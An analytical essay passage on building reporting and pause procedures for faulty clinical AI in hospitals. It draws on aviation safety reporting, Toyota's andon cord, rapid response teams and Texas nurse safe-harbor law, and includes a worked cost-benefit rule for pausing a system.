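Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can send reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). According to the *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts with aviation experience screen each report within five working days. They may phone the reporter for details, and they remove any identifying information. If a report describes a hazard, they can send an alert to whoever can fix it. After one alert, an FAA office found that a pilots' chart and a controllers' chart showed aircraft circling in different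 directions while waiting, and arranged a correction.

The programme also gives people a reason to report their own mistakes. If a pilot unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it to NASA within ten days, the FAA will not impose a fine or suspension, provided the pilot has had no violation in the previous five years. The waiver excludes crimes and accidents. Hospitals could copy this by promising not to punish nurses who follow a wrong AI recommendation in good faith and report it within ten days.

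In February 2026, NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts, or about one for every 250 reports. According to *ASRS Database Online*, NASA does not verify the reports. The system also has no power to make anyone fix a problem. Its staff credit it with contributing to several reforms, including a 1981 rule against distractions in the cockpit at critical moments, but they acknowledge that nobody can know how many accidents it has prevented.

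Reports are not enough if nobody has to act on them. On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board found in *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) that the Federal Aviation Administration had data showing repeated close encounters there and had failed to act on recommendations from local controllers.

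In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, Homendy (2026), the NTSB's chairwoman, told Congress that aeroplanes and helicopters on two local routes came within 500 feet of each other 348 times between January 2018 and February 2025. The FAA's own rules required it to review the helicopter routes every year, but it could produce no record of any review. The Washington Examiner's *NTSB* reports testimony that managers "often discouraged filing reports because it made the facility look bad". The FAA already had plenty of warnings, so extra reports to NASA might have changed nothing.

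American railways have tried a version that goes further. According to the Federal Railroad Administration, employees report close calls in confidence, and a team of workers, managers and regulators looks for the causes. The railway then makes changes, tracks the results and tells staff about them. Safety+Health's *'Close call' reporting system improves safety for railroads* reports that derailments fell by about 15 per cent at one of four railways that tested the system. That is encouraging, but the fall may have had other causes. A newer evaluation by the Federal Railroad Administration (2026) is mainly a guide to running such a scheme, because it examined how another railway had set up its pilot and how to strengthen it.

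Complaints about AI resemble aviation reports in that one person's near miss can reveal a hazard that threatens people elsewhere. But a pilot who nearly hits another aircraft usually knows it, whereas a nurse may never learn that a patient the software rated as stable got worse at home. Pilots also share their passengers' danger and are not at risk of being replaced by a chart. A nurse's complaint about software may be motivated more by concern about losing her job, so a hospital has more need to check it than NASA has to check a pilot's report about a faulty chart.

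### Toyota's cord and hospital emergency teams

On a Toyota assembly line, a worker who spots a problem pulls a cord or presses a button to call for help. A light shows where the problem is, and a team leader comes over. The line normally keeps moving until the car reaches a fixed point. If the worker and the leader have solved the problem by then, the leader cancels the call and the line doesn't stop. If they haven't, the line stops at that point.

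A hospital could use the same sequence for AI. A nurse's report would set a deadline for review, and the software would stop automatically unless a reviewer cleared it in time. Managers who wanted to keep the system running would then have a reason to hurry, whereas under an ordinary complaints procedure, delay benefits anyone who wants no change.

Evidence for the cord is mostly indirect. In 1984 Toyota and General Motors reopened a closed GM factory in California with many of its former workers, and quality improved greatly. But the factory also changed its training, management and job security, so nobody can say how much the cord contributed.

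Software faults are also harder to see than a badly fitted door, and may show up only across hundreds of patients. A hospital can tolerate far fewer mistaken stops than Toyota can, because stopping a good sepsis alert could lead to a patient's death, while stopping a production line costs money but rarely hurts anyone.

Hospital emergency teams avoid this problem because calling them doesn't stop anything. In many hospitals, a nurse can call a team of critical care staff if a patient's vital signs cross set limits, or simply because the nurse is worried, without having to prove that anything is wrong. If the patient turns out to be fine, the team has lost a few minutes.

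The evidence for these teams is mixed. MERIT, a randomised trial published in 2005, compared 12 Australian hospitals that introduced them with 11 that did not. Hospitals with teams had 8.7 emergency calls per 1,000 admissions, against 3.1 in the others. But the combined rate of cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned admissions to intensive care was 5.3 per 1,000 against 5.9, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Staff often failed to call the team even for patients who met the criteria. Later reviews found fewer cardiac arrests in hospitals with such teams, though they relied heavily on weaker before-and-after studies.

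An emergency team can examine the patient on the spot, but checking software usually means looking through logs and other patients' charts. Hospitals can still copy the emergency team's quick first check, which a nurse can request without having to justify the request. An on-call reviewer could examine the last 20 alerts within two hours and decide whether the problem needs a full investigation.

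### Safe harbor for nurses in Texas

Texas already protects nurses who object to an instruction, whether or not it comes from software. If an employer asks a nurse to do something that she believes would violate her duty to a patient, she can invoke "safe harbor" and have a committee review the request. According to the Texas Board of Nursing's *General Information About Safe Harbor* (2020), the right applies only where the employer must have such a committee, which depends on how many nurses the employer has.

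A Texas nurse must invoke Safe Harbor before starting the task. The Texas Board of Nursing explains that she gives her supervisor a short written notice or, if a patient needs her immediately, tells the supervisor, who writes it down. She then writes a detailed account before leaving work. She may carry out the task while she waits for the decision, unless it would be criminal or unprofessional, or she lacks the skill to do it safely.

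According to the Texas Board of Nursing's *BON Safe Harbor Resources for Facilities* (2020), the committee must finish within 14 days of the nurse's request. Managers with power over her job cannot sit on the committee and can attend its hearing only as witnesses. The hospital's nursing chief then has 48 hours to tell her what the committee decided and whether the chief agrees. A chief who disagrees must record the reasons.

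The Texas Occupations Code's *Request for Peer Review Committee Determination* (2025) bars employers from punishing a nurse who asks a peer review committee for a determination in good faith, meaning with a reasonable basis in fact or law. Contracts cannot remove this right. A nurse who also refuses the task has less protection. Her employer must consider the committee's finding before disciplining her for the refusal, but can depart from it if the nursing chief honestly believes the committee was wrong. If the dispute is about whether a doctor's order was medically reasonable, the medical staff or medical director decides.

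Adam Hart's case shows how this would work with an alert. If he had been in Texas, he could have invoked safe harbor when the charge nurse told him to start fluids for a patient on dialysis. But this would have protected him better than the patient, because the fluids were due within minutes and the committee could take two weeks. He could have given the fluids with his licence protected, or refused and hoped that the committee and the nursing chief would agree with him.

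It also reviews a particular request, so it could examine an order to obey the red banner without anyone examining the banner itself. But the form has space for general changes to the workplace, and a committee could use that space to recommend fixing the software.

It is unclear how often committees side with nurses. The Texas Board of Nursing tells nurses not to send it their forms, because the process is between nurses and their employers. This protects privacy, but it also means the state has no obvious source for counting the outcomes.

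New Mexico has a similar law, and *The Safe Harbor For Nurses Survey, One Year Later* gives some idea of how it worked at first. Of 463 respondents, 52 per cent knew about the law and 25 per cent said their employer had explained it. Although 21 per cent said that they or a colleague had been in a situation where using it seemed appropriate, only 8 per cent said that either had used it. Of those who answered whether a review with staff and a manager had followed, 80 per cent said no, and one nurse wrote that "the house supervisor laughed at us".

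The survey was open to any nurse in the state, so people with grievances may have been more likely to respond, and their comments were mostly about understaffing during the pandemic. Even so, the results are a reason not to assume that staff will use a right just because it exists. Among those who knew of a case, 6 per cent reported retaliation and 63 per cent did not know whether there had been any. Colleagues who hear nothing about the result of a case have little reason to trust the process.

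### When to pause a system

A reviewer who receives a serious complaint has to decide whether the system should run during the investigation. Let *p* be the chance that the complaint is right, *H* the daily harm from the system if it is faulty, and *B* its daily benefit if it is sound. (In the earlier calculation of the cost of delay, *p* was the chance that the system was sound.) Pausing is better when

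p × H > (1 − p) × B

The left side is the expected harm that a pause would prevent each day, and the right side is the expected benefit that it would lose. Rearranging gives the lowest chance that justifies a pause, B / (B + H).

Suppose the complaint has a 20 per cent chance of being right and a sound system does 1 unit of good a day. If a faulty system does 10 units of harm a day, a pause prevents 2 units of harm a day on average and loses 0.8 units of good, so the hospital should pause even though the complaint is probably wrong. If a faulty system does only 2 units of harm a day, a pause prevents 0.4 units of harm and loses the same 0.8 units of good, so the system should keep running. A pause is justified when the chance that the complaint is right exceeds about 9 per cent in the first case and 33 per cent in the second.

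These figures assume that the hospital must either leave the system alone or switch it off everywhere with nothing in its place, but it can often pause only part of the system. If the complaint is that the banner misfires after physiotherapy, the hospital could hide it for an hour after each patient's session and leave it on for everyone else. If this prevents 90 per cent of the harm and gives up 10 per cent of the benefit, the partial pause is worthwhile even when *H* is 2.

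A safe fallback has a similar effect. If nurses check each patient more often while the software is off, and the extra checks preserve three quarters of the software's benefit, the expected loss from a pause falls from 0.8 to 0.2.

| With *p* = 0.2 and *B* = 1 | Harm prevented per day | Benefit lost per day | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| *H* = 10, full pause | 2.00 | 0.80 | Pause |
| *H* = 2, full pause | 0.40 | 0.80 | Keep running |
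| *H* = 2, partial pause | 0.36 | 0.08 | Partial pause |
| *H* = 2, full pause with a good fallback | 0.40 | 0.20 | Pause |

The fallback has to work in practice. Nurses who have relied on software for years may be slow at doing the work themselves, and a ward may not have enough staff for extra checks. A hospital should rehearse the fallback before it needs it. If the fallback is dangerous, its expected harm belongs on the right-hand side of the inequality, which makes pausing harder to justify.

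A faster review reduces the loss from a wrong decision. If the hospital pauses a sound system, it loses 14 units of benefit during a 14-day review and 3 during a 3-day review. Speed alone does not change whether pausing is the better choice, because it shrinks the possible gains and losses in the same proportion. But speed can change the choice when stopping and restarting the system brings a fixed loss, such as time spent retraining staff. With *H* at 10, a pause gains 1.2 units a day on average, or 16.8 over a 14-day review and 3.6 over a 3-day review. If switching loses 5 units, pausing is worthwhile only for the longer review.

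A quick first check can also change *p*. Suppose a two-hour review of recent alerts finds signs of a fault in 90 per cent of faulty systems and 10 per cent of sound ones. If the review finds signs of a fault, the chance that the complaint is right rises from 20 to 69 per cent, and the hospital should pause the system even when *H* is 2. If it finds none, the chance falls to about 3 per cent, and the system should keep running even when *H* is 10.

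A hospital can keep collecting evidence about an alert while it is paused. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (Khan and Schnipper, 2026) describes how a Boston hospital runs new alerts in "silent mode" for a few weeks, recording when they would have appeared without showing them to anyone. A hospital could put a disputed alert back into silent mode and compare its hidden warnings with what happened to the patients. Reviewers would have to watch those warnings closely enough to step in if one pointed to an obvious danger.

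Silent mode is less useful for an AI agent because an agent affects the world through its actions. If staff suspect that an agent is renewing the wrong prescriptions, the hospital could let it draft renewals but require a pharmacist to approve each one. Someone would also have to deal with the prescriptions the agent had already sent. Practitioners often have no chance to override an agent before it acts, so the right to stop it matters more.

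Nobody will know *p*, *B* and *H* exactly, but the rule depends only on the ratio of *H* to *B*, and a rough figure is often enough. The hospital should estimate it when it buys the system, before anyone has a complaint to defend or dismiss. It should also consider who bears the harm, because a system that slightly helps most patients can be very dangerous for a few.

### The parts of a reporting channel

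The Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI's *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* is a useful indication of how far American hospital guidance has got. The Joint Commission accredits hospitals, and the coalition develops advice on AI with hospitals and technology companies. The Coalition for Health AI (2025) announced the guidance on 17 September 2025 as a first instalment, with plans for more detailed playbooks and a voluntary certification programme.

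The table compares it with a channel that could support the rights described above. The time limits are suggestions, partly modelled on those in Texas.

| Part | A workable rule | The 2025 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | A button in the software, or a spoken report that a supervisor writes down | Record AI events in existing incident systems |
| Independent reviewer | Someone who did not choose the system and can see its logs | A designated person for AI safety, with no rule on independence |
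| Reply deadline | A first check within a day and a reasoned answer within 14 days | None |
| Pause threshold | A ratio of harm to benefit, set for each system at purchase | None |
| Expiry | A pause ends after 14 days unless the reviewer finds a fault or needs a stated extension | None |
| Protection of reporters | No punishment for honest reports, including reports of one's own errors | Confidential reports to outside bodies, with no rule on retaliation |
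| Published counts | Reports received, upheld, rejected and still open | Updates for the hospital's board, but no public count |

The guidance is strongest on sharing what hospitals learn. It recommends that they send anonymised reports to an independent organisation that can look for patterns across many sites, as NASA does for aviation. It also recommends that they agree with vendors on how to report problems. Reporting is voluntary, which the two organisations defend as a way to avoid regulation that could stifle innovation. Voluntary reporting may encourage hospitals to be candid, but it also allows them to leave out their worst failures.

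It calls for hospitals to monitor AI tools regularly, and to check those that inform clinical decisions more often. It does not give a nurse who reports a fault the right to an answer, so a hospital could follow all of it and still leave her complaint unread for months. It also does not specify when a hospital should switch a tool off.

Such delays are common enough to plan for. Khan and Schnipper interviewed 22 people at the Boston hospital between September 2023 and March 2024, including 15 clinicians who received alerts. A member of the information systems team described spending months updating alerts to match a new policy on dyes for scans. A committee might not meet for another month, and could then send the question to a different committee. One clinical leader said that users could explain what was wrong only in the comment box. The study covered one hospital, and most people the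 researchers approached did not reply, but the account fits the slow corrections found elsewhere.

A report should give someone enough information to start investigating without a meeting. It needs the time, the software's output and what the practitioner saw, most of which the software can fill in automatically. The Texas rule allowing a spoken request is worth copying, because a nurse with an urgent concern may not have time to type. In the Sydney hospitals that Kinlay and colleagues studied, staff sometimes followed up a clinician's report by searching records across the hospital for the same error. This is a sensible next step because it can show how many times the error occurred.

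The reviewer's standard matters as much as their independence. The information systems member in Boston judged an alert partly by whether it fired as designed, and thought a 20 per cent acceptance rate was really good. Clinicians cared more about whether the alert helped with the patient in front of them. A reviewer who checks only whether the software follows its design will reject a correct complaint about a bad design. The hospital also cannot repair some faults, because the vendor controls the code. The reviewer then needs the authority to switch the feature off or restrict its use until the vendor acts.

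A temporary stop should expire so that it doesn't become a veto. If the same group can start a new 14-day stop whenever one ends, the system may never run again, so a second stop should require new evidence. Managers must also finish the review by the deadline, or they could restart a dangerous system just by letting the stop expire. If a system's harm is high relative to its benefit, it should stay paused until someone signs a decision that gives reasons. Other systems can restart while the review continues.

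The power to stop a system should match the scale of the danger. A nurse should be able to stop it for her own patient, and the nurse in charge could stop it on the ward for a shift. Stopping it across the hospital should require a decision by the on-call reviewer or a preset number of separate reports. This would limit how many people a single mistaken objection affects, while still allowing a stop to be extended quickly when the objection is well supported.

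People who report a fault should be protected from retaliation even if the reviewer rejects the report, as long as they had a reasonable basis for it. People who knowingly make false reports should lose that protection. Hospitals can withhold the names of people who file reports from managers, as NASA's aviation safety reporting program withholds them from the FAA, though on a small ward the details of a report may still reveal who filed it.

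Publishing the counts would let staff see whether the channel works and give the hospital an estimate of *p* for its next decision. If the hospital upheld 20 of its last 100 complaints, 20 per cent is a reasonable starting point. Complaints that name a checkable cause may need a separate, higher estimate.

The count depends on the reviewer, who can make complaints look unreliable by rejecting them. An outsider should therefore recheck a random sample of the rejections. Suppose the outsider examines 20 of the 80 rejected complaints and finds that 5 were right. That suggests about 20 of the 80 were right, so along with the 20 that were upheld, roughly 40 of the original 100 complaints were justified. The sample is small, but it would raise the hospital's estimate of *p* from 20 to 40 per cent. In the example where a faulty system does 2 units of harm a day, that would change the decision from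 keeping the system running to pausing it.
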